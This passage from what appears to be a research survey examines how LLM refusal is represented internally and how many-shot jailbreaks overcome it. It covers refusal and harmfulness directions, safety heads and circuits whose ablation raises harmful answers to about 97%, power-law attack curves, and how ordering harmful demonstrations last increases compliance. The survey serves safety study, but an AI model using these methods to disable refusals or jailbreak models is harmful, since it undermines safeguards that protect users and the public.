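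### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represents harm or refusal, because the two nearly always occur together in their data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. For example, a model could refuse the harmless request "How do I kill the lights in my room?" because of the word "kill".

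They compared two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. The model can draw on the whole request at both. They first found that refusal depended on the template. Llama 3 8B refused 96% of harmful instructions in the normal format but only 59% when the template tokens after the instruction were removed.

At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over harmful requests that the model refused and over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored every mismatched request by its state h:

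s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful average) − cos(h, answered-harmless average)

A positive score means the state lies closer to those of refused harmful requests. At the last instruction token, harmful requests the model had answered mostly scored positive and harmless requests it had refused mostly scored negative, so the states grouped by harm. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model refused. This happened in all three chat models tested, although in Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in later layers.

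These scores are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also extracted a direction at each position and steered with it. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the average states of refused and accepted instructions at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, while the states of unseen refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Yet adding either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

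Refusal rates therefore could not show whether the directions do different things, so Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Judging a request harmful normally makes a refusal more likely, but in this test it should make the model say "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse on its own should make it say "No".

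For harmless requests, the models normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these replies to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, but adding the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, since a vector with no effect would leave the same reply. But subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the vector did have an effect, apparently on whether the reply sounded like a refusal. The results with the harmfulness direction are more convincing, because that direction changed the model's stated judgment both ways.

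Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores at the last instruction token hardly changed. Some jailbreaks likewise weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. So a model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. The answer of *shared reading, separate refusal decision* requires this but does not by itself explain it.

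### How researchers find safety heads

Finding a refusal direction does not identify the components that produce it, because many components contribute to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues began to identify them in Qwen 1.8B by projecting each attention head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction and studying the eight heads that contributed most. These heads normally attended to the instruction, so they probably carry information from the request to the point where the answer begins.

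Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched for important heads by ablating them. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, measures how much the model's output probabilities for a harmful request q change without head h:

Ships(q, h) = KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p · ln(p / p′)

where p is the probability of each output from the intact model, p′ its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all outputs. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability 0.9. If ablating a head lowers this to 0.5, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it lowers it only to 0.85, the score is about 0.01.

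The score does not record the direction of the change. A head whose ablation raised the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 would score 0.14, even though the head had been suppressing refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model already refuses so consistently that a large change almost always means a shift towards compliance. This is plausible, but relying on it makes the follow-up test of the model's actual answers essential.

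They ablated heads in two ways. "Undifferentiated attention" makes a head spread its attention equally over the current token and all earlier ones. "Scaling contribution" leaves the attention alone and shrinks the head's output almost to zero. When they applied undifferentiated attention to the highest-scoring head for each harmful request, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, an assistant built from the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%.

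A head that matters for one request may not matter for others, so Zhou and colleagues also devised a score for a whole set of requests. They stacked the model's top-layer activations on these requests into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes along which the activations vary. They did the same after ablating a head. The score is the sum of the angles between the main axes before and after, so it is zero if the ablation leaves the axes unchanged.

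Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Add each remaining head in turn to the group, ablate them together, and compute the score.
3. Keep the head that gives the highest score, then repeat until the group reaches its target size, usually no more than five.

Ablating two attention heads together can have a large effect even when ablating either one alone has little. In Llama-2-7b-chat, only a few of the 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect when ablated one at a time. The damage to safety peaked when a group of about three heads was ablated. Ablating more began to produce nonsense, which was not counted as a harmful answer.

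Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna shared many of their safety heads. They also replaced the aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, which had received no safety training, and the aligned model remained nearly as safe. Safety training may therefore have taught other parts of the model to use information that its attention heads already collected.

In *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues replaced this kind of step-by-step search with one that a model's training methods can carry out. They attached a switch to each head and neuron, set by a number z. The value m = sigmoid(z) lies between 0 and 1, and the switch is on when m exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. An optimiser then adjusts all the z values together to minimise

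KL(full model ‖ model with only the switched-on parts) + λ × (sum of the m values)

The first term keeps the behaviour the same on the chosen data, and the second, weighted by λ, favours a small circuit. An on/off switch gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so the method treats the switch as smooth when calculating the adjustments.

Yu and colleagues report a safety circuit made up of 3.03% of the heads (which would be about 31 in a model with 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons. Ablating the circuit raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. Because the ablation covered heads and neurons together, this result does not show how much the heads contribute on their own.

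### Do these parts also serve general ability?

Ablating the circuit in *SafeSeek* left 92.1% of the model's general capability intact. Zhou and colleagues also found little loss after ablating safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. On five question sets, including reading comprehension, school science and common sense, the ablated model usually did better than the same model after general pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller.

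The heads and neurons that matter most for refusal seem to do little else that general tests can detect, but they may still matter for in-context learning. Zhou and colleagues used questions without demonstrations, so a head that reads examples could have been mistaken for a pure safety head. The 8% average loss in *SafeSeek* could reflect a slight decline in every ability or a severe decline in one.

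### Does refusal have a compact circuit?

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, got a very different result. He ablated each attention head of Qwen2.5-1.5B separately, 12 in each of 28 layers, and none of the 336 ablations reduced refusal at all. He confirmed that the ablations had taken effect by checking that they changed the model's next-token scores. Ablating a whole attention layer also left refusal at 100% in most cases, and in the others the model could no longer write sensible text. In a 14-billion-parameter model with heavier safety training, he again found no single component whose removal selectively ended refusal.

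The type of ablation could account for much of the disagreement. When Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention of the heads that Sahara had selected, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered rose by an average of 68 percentage points on one dataset and 63 on another. When they instead shrank head outputs, using the heads selected with that method, the share rose by 2 points on the first dataset and not at all on the second. The ten highest-scoring heads under the two methods also hardly overlapped. A researcher who only shrank outputs could therefore have found almost no effect even in Llama-2-7b-chat, the source of the best-known example of a safety head.

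Zhou and colleagues think that safety heads extract crucial information from the request, and that other parts of the model may compensate when a head's output disappears. Alternatively, flattening a head's attention may disturb later layers that would have worked well without the head, because the head still adds a vector at normal strength, but that vector is now an average over the whole prompt. If so, flattening overstates how much refusal depends on the head, even though the fall in safety is real.

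Redundancy would also explain why ablating a single component fails where ablating several dozen heads and many neurons succeeds. Hawasly and Boughorbel suspected redundant paths in a Llama model that kept refusing many requests after they removed a safety direction. Kwon did not test MLP neurons or sparse features, so his results do not contradict the inclusion of neurons in the *SafeSeek* circuit.

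Differences in measurement matter too. Ships records any change in probability, but Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases, in a model that refused every harmful prompt to begin with. A drop in the probability of refusal from 0.999 to 0.8 would register on Ships but could leave the most likely response unchanged. Phrase matching would also count as a refusal any answer that apologises and then complies. The models may also differ. If safety heads come largely from pretraining, a Llama model could have a few decisive ones and a Qwen model none.

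Kwon also disputes that a single direction carries the decision. He compared 41 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused with 29 that it answered under the same conditions. The best single direction separated them with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a probe that used all directions reached about 0.85. The sample is small, and one model from another family showed no such gain. Arditi and colleagues also made a different comparison, between harmful and harmless requests, which are much easier to tell apart.

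A model can have a refusal direction even if no small set of attention heads produces it. Suppose ten heads each add one unit along the direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds five. Ablating any one head leaves nine units, so the model still refuses. Erasing the direction from the residual stream removes all ten contributions. This toy example fits most of the evidence. Interventions on the direction have large effects in many models, while interventions on a single head have large effects only in some models and with some types of ablation. To reset the refusal stage, a researcher would therefore do better to restore the residual stream at the template tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the strongest trace of the decision.

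## Do harmful and benign demonstrations follow the same learning curve?

If harmful demonstrations act on a model as benign ones such as translation pairs do, the effect of both should grow with the number of examples in a similar way. Researchers can check this from the model's outputs alone. Anil and colleagues did this to test their conjecture that the mechanisms are similar.

### The power law

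"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023 and have newer successors, so their success rates are out of date, but the shape of the curves still matters. With four harmful demonstrations in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to 0.4% of requests for deceptive content. The share rose to 5.9% with 16 demonstrations, 36.7% with 64 and 72.7% with 205.

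Percentages this close to zero can hide a change that is already under way, so Anil and colleagues also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A loss of 0 means the answer is certain, and a loss of 4.6 means it has a probability of 1%. Averaged over many requests, the loss fell with the number of demonstrations n as

loss(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

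where K is the floor that the loss approaches as n grows. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log loss = log C − α · log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the height of the line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and α sets its steepness, which they call the slope. They interpret the intercept as the model's resistance before it has learned much from the prompt, and the slope as the speed at which it learns.

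With invented values of C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the loss is 4 after one demonstration (a probability of about 2%), 1 after 16 (37%) and 0.5 after 64 (61%). If a developer doubles C, an attacker needs four times as many demonstrations to reach the same loss. If the developer reduces α to 0.1, reaching a loss of 1 takes about a million demonstrations instead of 16. Anil and colleagues cared so much about the slope because a higher intercept only increases the number of demonstrations a jailbreak needs, and context windows keep growing.

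The slope was similar across four categories of harmful request, and changing the format of the dialogue moved the intercept but not the slope. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they learned faster from the demonstrations.

### The comparison with harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues then measured loss on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, which covered logic, general knowledge and common sense. The loss on the target answers also fell along power laws, which Anil and colleagues took as some evidence for their conjecture.

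Anil and colleagues ran the harmless tasks on Claude 2.0's base model, but the harmful demonstrations on models that had already had safety training. A base model has no trained refusals to overcome, so the comparison leaves out the part of the model that the question is about. The comparison also concerns only whether both sets of curves follow power laws, which can have quite different slopes. The argument does not depend on the slopes being equal.

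Long answers also make these curves hard to interpret. Anil and colleagues summed the loss over every token of an answer, and for malicious requests the totals reached several hundred. The choice between refusing and complying can explain only a small part of that, because going from a 0.1% chance of complying to near certainty lowers the loss by about 7. Much of the rest presumably depends on how predictable the wording is, and demonstrations in the same style make the wording easier to predict. Learning a style from examples is ordinary in-context learning, so these curves could resemble benign ones even if harmful demonstrations weakened refusal by a separate route. Agarwal (2024) similarly warns in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that prediction loss is a limited guide to how well a model performs a task from examples.

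Anil and colleagues tested for traits such as psychopathy with yes/no questions, which largely avoid this problem because the answers are so short. The loss followed a power law on these questions too. But a yes/no question about the model's attitudes isn't a request for harmful help, so the model has nothing to refuse in the usual sense.

The harmful and harmless curves differed in one respect. Anil and colleagues tried a longer formula that adds a term for the number of model parameters. It accurately described two harmless sets, TruthfulQA and the GSM8K mathematics problems, in models with up to 52 billion parameters, but it did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions. With only one harmful set and two harmless ones, this is a hint at most, and the difference could come from the yes/no format of the psychopathy questions.

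### Why would a power law arise?

Anil and colleagues also offered a toy model of in-context learning, a simplification of the findings on task vectors and function vectors:

1. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token.
2. One attention head in a middle layer attends equally to all of those tokens and writes the average of what it finds to the final question.
3. Later layers use that average, and nothing else from the demonstrations, to produce the answer.

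Let v(i) be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to demonstration i. With n demonstrations it writes the average of v(1) to v(n). The average varies from prompt to prompt around some typical vector v, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Later layers turn the vector into a probability of success. Small deviations from v in opposite directions mostly cancel when one averages over prompts, but the curvature of the function leaves a remainder proportional to the variance. So

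average success(n) ≈ success with unlimited demonstrations + constant/n

which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Attention to the token that marks the start of the text gives the same exponent by another route, because the share of attention that this token receives also shrinks roughly as 1/n.

The toy model explains how a power law can arise but not why slopes differ. Its exponent is always 1 under the usual loss, while the fitted slopes changed with model size. Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism in real models to future work. The derivation does not depend on what the vectors contain, so one head could average over translation pairs and a different head over harmful exchanges, and both would produce the same 1/n curve.

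### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through supervised learning and reinforcement learning, the two stages of ordinary safety training. Each stage raised the intercept, making a harmful answer less likely at the start of the curve, but neither reduced the slope, so further demonstrations still lowered the loss at the same rate.

They then trained on the attack itself. For supervised learning, they wrote harmless answers to prompts with up to ten demonstrations, some harmful and some benign, and tested the model with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot jailbreak prompts, and penalised harmful answers. Both methods raised the intercept for harmful answers but left the slope and the floor K largely unchanged. A higher floor would also have protected the model.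 Ackerman and Panickssery later found that similar fine-tuning did flatten the slope, so training does not always leave it unchanged.

After the supervised training, benign demonstrations no longer made benign answers any more likely, so their slope fell towards zero while the harmful slope stayed where it was. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned to produce benign answers without demonstrations, so the demonstrations had nothing left to teach it. This is a simpler explanation than half of a double dissociation, which the result also looks like because one kind of learning seems lost and the other kept. A flat curve can mean either that a mechanism has stopped working or that it has no room to show an effect.

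The training results suggest that a model's initial tendency to refuse is partly independent of the effect of demonstrations, since training changed the first without much affecting the second. But all three candidate answers allow this. Under *shared machinery*, training could strengthen refusal and leave the general ability to follow examples intact. Training could also strengthen refusal under *separate refusal suppression*, without changing the separate mechanism through which demonstrations weaken it.

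### A Bayesian account of the curve

Bayesian accounts describe in-context learning as a change in the odds between two behaviours. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Independent pieces of evidence add up when the odds are expressed as logarithms. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a negative log-odds means a probability below 50%.

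In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) fitted a law of this kind with separate terms for the prior probability of a task and the efficiency of learning. In controlled experiments, they used further training to suppress a model's behaviour, then brought it back with demonstrations. The law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. In GPT-2 models, it fitted the data about as well as existing scaling laws did, an early sign that the shape of a curve is not enough to identify one explanation.

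Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a revision of a 2025 paper, put demonstrations and steering into one equation:

log-odds of the target behaviour = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m

Here b is the prior log-odds, before the model has any demonstrations. N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α determine how much evidence they supply. The last term is the effect of a steering vector added with strength m. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts log-odds x into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

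The exponent 1 − α comes from an assumption. An ideal reasoner would count every demonstration fully, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount of N^(−α) because earlier studies, including Anil and colleagues', found power laws. A good fit therefore shows that the equation is compatible with those power laws but does not independently confirm them.

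The example below uses invented values: a prior log-odds of −6, and evidence of 0.8 × N^0.7.

| Demonstrations | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2.1 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 16 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 39% |
| 32 | 9.1 | +3.1 | 95% |

Each added demonstration contributes less evidence than the one before, yet compliance seems to jump between 4 and 32 demonstrations because the sigmoid is steepest near 50%. The model reaches 50% compliance at about 18 demonstrations. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds is equivalent to raising the prior from −6 to −4, and it moves the crossing point to about 10. Safety training that lowers the prior to −8 moves it to about 27. Neither changes how much evidence each demonstration contributes. Anil and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when training raised the intercept and left the slope unchanged.

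### How well does the equation fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested it mainly on yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answers in the demonstrations matched one of five personas. Three were harmful (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two not necessarily so (moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning). The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and added steering vectors of different strengths at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering shifted the learning curve sideways, as the equation predicts, and predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Two other small models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar figures.

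Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation's four parameters separately for each persona and model, using 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of demonstrations, and predicted the results at a few neighbouring strengths left out of each fit. This tests whether the equation interpolates smoothly within a persona, but not whether the values fitted to one behaviour predict another, which would be closer to evidence for a common mechanism.

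The same equation also fitted a harmless task. The model had to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped, so it had to override the words' ordinary meaning. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas. The correlation was 0.87 for personas the model was already inclined to adopt, such as one with an interest in science.

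These comparisons are better matched than those of Anil and colleagues because the same chat models saw both the harmful and the harmless demonstrations. But the harmful demonstrations are persona answers, in which an assistant agrees with a psychopathic statement rather than answering a harmful request. The fits describe how examples overcome a trained preference, and refusal may or may not work the same way.

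Steering and demonstrations also have additive effects on the output, but they act differently inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding one example to the prompts used to compute a steering vector made it much less similar to the vector computed without examples. At equal magnitude, vectors from longer prompts also had a weaker effect. The researchers could not explain this, and they leave open how a model would carry out the updating their equation describes.

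### Prompts that mix harmful and benign demonstrations

A prompt can contain evidence in both directions. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied models that accept images as well as text, and describe them as having a safe and a harmful mode. With k(h) harmful and k(b) benign demonstrations, their equation is

log-odds of the harmful mode = prior + α · k(h) − β · k(b)

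where α is now the average evidence from a harmful demonstration and β the average evidence from a benign one. A further term reduces the total when harmful demonstrations resemble one another. That fits an earlier result from Anil and colleagues, who found that demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception, while demonstrations from many categories did.

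Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with demonstrations that also contained adversarial alterations. On text attacks, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% with no demonstrations to 46.9% with 12. With eight demonstrations, the rate was 12.2% when two were harmful, 28.6% when four were, and 35.7% when all were. Since two harmful and six benign demonstrations left the rate close to the original 10.8%, the equation implies that a harmful demonstration carried about three times as much evidence as a benign one.

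The results support the direction of the effects better than they support the equation. The success rates can be converted into log-odds by assuming that the harmful mode always produces a harmful answer and the safe mode never does. Under this assumption, the first four harmful demonstrations added about 1.2 to GPT-5.4's log-odds, the next four 0.3 and the last four 0.5. If each demonstration contributed equally, these increases would be equal. The discount that Bigelow and colleagues use would explain part of the difference, as would a harmful mode that often fails to produce a harmful answer.

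The equation also counts every benign demonstration against compliance. That makes sense for refusal-style responses, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of safe evidence. It is less clearly right for the benign demonstrations that Dai and Patel mix with harmful ones, because the assistant complies in those too.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes in the internal states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They grouped the states into one, two, three or four clusters, and two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. This suggests that the states differ mainly in one respect across prompts, but it does not show which parts of the network move a state from one cluster to the other. Either a single circuit with two outcomes or two circuits could produce these clusters.

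Counting demonstrations as evidence seems to explain the effect of explicit instructions less well. Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusal before prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the attack success rate on deceptive requests fell only from 61% to 54%, as one would expect if 20 examples had to outweigh 205. Warnings placed before and after the demonstrations cut the rate to 2%. The Bayesian equations can fit this result by treating a short warning as a large shift in the prior or as evidence worth many demonstrations, but neither description explains how the warning works.

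### Can the same curve come from different circuits?

The log-odds of compliance is a difference between two quantities, the model's push to answer and its push to refuse. The curve records only the difference. Suppose the push to answer starts at 4 and the push to refuse at 10, which gives the prior of −6 from the earlier example. Here are two circuits that would turn this prior into the same curve:

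- **Pattern following.** The heads that learn translation from examples also read the harmful demonstrations, and they increase the push to answer by 0.8 × N^0.7. The push to refuse stays at 10. After 32 demonstrations the model has 13.1 against 10.
- **Refusal weakening.** Other heads respond to the harmful demonstrations by reducing the push to refuse by 0.8 × N^0.7. The push to answer stays at 4. After 32 demonstrations the model has 4 against 0.9.

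The difference is 3.1 in both cases, so compliance is 95%. The two models would have the same compliance rate at every number of demonstrations, and a steering vector that added 2 to the log-odds would shift both curves equally. Fitting the equation to either model's curve would give the same four numbers. If the second model also learned translation at the same rate through its translation heads, its harmful and benign curves would match exactly even though they came from different parts of the network.

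The models differ only when a researcher interferes with them. Disabling the translation heads has these effects:

| Harmful demonstrations | Both models intact | Pattern following, heads disabled | Refusal weakening, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 | 39% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 32 | 95% | 0.2% | 95% |

Matching curves rule out some mechanisms, such as one that responds only to the first few demonstrations or one that never responds. But many mechanisms add up evidence from examples, and a transformer could contain several of them.

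Even gradual accumulation is uncertain, because the curves are averages. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 random sequences of demonstrations at each length, and they note that it fits these averages better than the raw data. A model could switch abruptly from refusing to complying on each of 100 prompts, at a different point for each. If it had switched on 2 prompts by the 4th demonstration, 39 by the 16th and 95 by the 32nd, the average would follow the same smooth curve as in the example, although no single prompt changed gradually.

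Different learning curves would not prove that the circuits differ. A single circuit could start from prior log-odds of −2 for one behaviour and −6 for another, and the first would reach 50% after about 4 demonstrations and the second after about 18. Models learned swapped sentiment labels more slowly in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, which could reflect a lower prior, less evidence per example or a separate mechanism.

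## Do harmful demonstrations teach a task or change the model's picture of the assistant?

A learning curve shows how strongly the examples in a prompt affect a model, but not what the model learns from them. Many examples of an assistant answering harmful requests could teach the model what to do with a request, or what sort of assistant is answering.

On the *task reading*, the model infers a mapping from the harmful demonstrations, as it would from translation pairs, and applies it to the final request. The mapping here is "request in, answer out", and the model could represent it as a task vector. On the *persona reading*, the model infers what kind of assistant is speaking and continues as that assistant would. "Infer" here means only that the examples shift the probabilities of the model's next words.

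Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the idea behind the persona reading. A model that has learned to predict text can continue the speech of many characters, because its training text is full of them. Further training makes it favour one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Each demonstration is then evidence about the character:

P(response | request, demonstrations) = Σ P(response | request, c) · P(c | demonstrations)

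The sum runs over the possible characters c, and the demonstrations affect the response only through the second factor. Bigelow and colleagues start from the same formula but apply it to "concepts" in general, which could include tasks as well as characters.

### What each reading predicts

If harmful demonstrations teach the model a task, the effect of adding harmless demonstrations to the same prompt depends on how broad a task the model has inferred. If the task is "answer whatever the user asks", harmless examples support it as well as harmful ones do, so compliance with harmful requests should rise. If the task is "answer harmful requests", harmless examples are irrelevant.

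The persona reading alone doesn't determine whether harmless demonstrations counteract harmful ones. In an example with invented numbers, a default assistant answers 1% of harmful requests and a reckless one answers 50%. Each harmful demonstration then multiplies the odds of the reckless assistant by 50, though real models shift far more slowly. If both assistants answer 95% of ordinary requests well, a harmless demonstration doesn't change the odds. It lowers them only if the reckless assistant is also worse at ordinary work. If that assistant answered only 76% of ordinary requests well, each harmless demonstration would multiply the odds by 0.8, and ten would cut them to about a tenth.

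Harmless examples could also weaken the effect of harmful ones even if the model infers nothing about the assistant's character. In the toy model from Anil and colleagues, an attention head averages over all the demonstrations. Adding 24 harmless examples to 8 harmful ones would cut the harmful share of that average to a quarter. Compliance would fall towards its level without demonstrations, but not below it.

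Transfer to unrelated topics distinguishes the readings better. A model that has inferred the task "answer whatever the user asks" should answer many kinds of harmful request, but there is no reason to expect worse answers to harmless questions. On the persona reading, its answers to unrelated questions should get worse too, because an assistant that helps people commit fraud is probably careless in other ways.

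Formatting is a weaker test. If every response in the examples begins with "Answer:", the task reading treats that label as part of the mapping, so the model should copy it. On the persona reading, the model could copy the label and still refuse, because the label is almost no evidence about the assistant's character. But the task reading also allows this result if the model learns one mapping for layout and another for whether to answer.

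### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

Dai and Patel measured how harmless and harmful demonstrations combine in four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses requests wrote the answers in both kinds of demonstration. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns in a conversation, with the harmless ones first and the harmful ones last. The final turn was one of 1,404 harmful queries from three safety benchmarks, and they ran each query with two random selections of demonstrations.

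They compared three hypotheses about the probability of compliance, where N(b) is the number of harmless demonstrations and N(h) the number of harmful ones:

- **Total count:** compliance depends only on N(b) + N(h), so the two kinds are interchangeable.
- **Harmful count:** compliance depends only on N(h).
- **Joint count:** compliance depends on both numbers, and harmless demonstrations may raise it (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

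The total-count hypothesis corresponds to the broad mapping, "answer whatever the user asks". The harmful-count hypothesis fits the narrow mapping, but it also fits a persona reading in which ordinary helpfulness is not evidence about the assistant's character.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations and varying the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance differed significantly between the mixtures at every total. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS, which refused most harmful queries whatever the prompt contained. When the harmless requests were close rewrites of the harmful ones, GPT-OSS showed no significant difference at any total.

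They then held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted

log-odds of compliance = β0 + β1 · log(N(h) + 1) + β2 · log(N(b) + 1)

A β2 of zero means that harmless demonstrations have no effect. The last column below converts each coefficient into the change in the odds of compliance when the number of harmless demonstrations goes from 0 to 31, assuming natural logarithms.

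| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β2 | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

In Gemma, 31 harmless demonstrations would reduce a 50% compliance rate to about 33%. The effect in GPT-OSS is statistically significant but small, and OLMo's coefficient is close enough to zero that any effect there must also be small.

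The harmless demonstrations came first, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the final query. Distance therefore can't explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that these models infer a "helpful and harmless" persona from the ordinary exchanges, which strengthens refusal. In their tests, harmless requests that sound dangerous and the close rewrites produced the same trends as ordinary chat. But those tests fixed the total number of demonstrations and changed the harmful share, so compliance would fall with fewer harmful examples even if the harmless ones did nothing. The evidence for dilution therefore comes from the runs with ordinary chat.

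A result from their formatting experiments is better evidence for the persona reading. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied about 10.5 points less often than with no demonstrations. With 32 harmful ones out of 64, it complied 7 points more often, and with 48 out of 64, 17 points more often. If harmless examples only took up attention that harmful ones would otherwise receive, compliance should not have fallen below the starting rate. Something in the harmless examples made Llama more likely to refuse. They may have strengthened the model's picture of a conventional assistant, but a harmful request may also stand out more after dozens of harmless ones.

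*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a similar drift in a different setting. Models instructed to play a character were at first more willing than usual to follow harmful queries. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these queries and behaved more like models without a character. But in some conversations they also refused more harmless queries over time, so growing caution could account for part of the change.

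### A change during training

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless demonstrations changed. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, β2 was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, then brought β2 down to −0.011. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β2 almost unchanged at −0.012.

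After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo behaved partly as the broad mapping predicts, since examples of ordinary helpfulness made it more willing to help with harmful requests. After preference optimisation, only harmful examples had this effect. The same model can therefore fit different hypotheses at different points in its training.

Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but their comparison covers only one model family. A training stage also combines a method with a particular set of data, so the same method might not have the same effect with other data. Dai and Patel leave open whether refusal and general helpfulness became separate inside the model or only in its behaviour.

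### The order of the examples

The order of the demonstrations affects compliance, but all three hypotheses treat compliance as a function of counts alone. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo, while compliance in GPT-OSS hardly changed. Since the counts were the same in every arrangement, even the joint-count hypothesis is incomplete for three of the four models.

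An ideal reasoner trying to identify a fixed character would also ignore the order of the examples. Both readings can explain the effect of order with an extra assumption. Attention heads may give more weight to recent examples, whatever they extract from them, or the model may allow for a character who changes during the conversation.

The effect of order also depended on how many demonstrations were harmful. With only 16 harmful demonstrations among 64, Gemma complied with 51.1% of queries when they came last and with 22–32% in the other arrangements. With 48, it complied slightly more often when harmful and harmless demonstrations alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). The harmless demonstrations ran out partway through the alternating prompt, so it also ended with 32 harmful ones in a row. If Gemma gave more weight to recent demonstrations, the two arrangements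 should therefore produce similar rates.

### Copying the format without complying

In a separate experiment, Dai and Patel began every response in the demonstrations with either the neutral label "Answer:" or a phrase offering help. They counted how often models copied the opening, separately for refusals and compliant responses.

Llama used the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the offer of help in 51.5%. A model that offers help and then refuses has clearly used part of the demonstrations. Gemma used the offer of help in 52.1% of its compliant responses but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was between the two, and GPT-OSS usually gave a stock refusal with neither opening.

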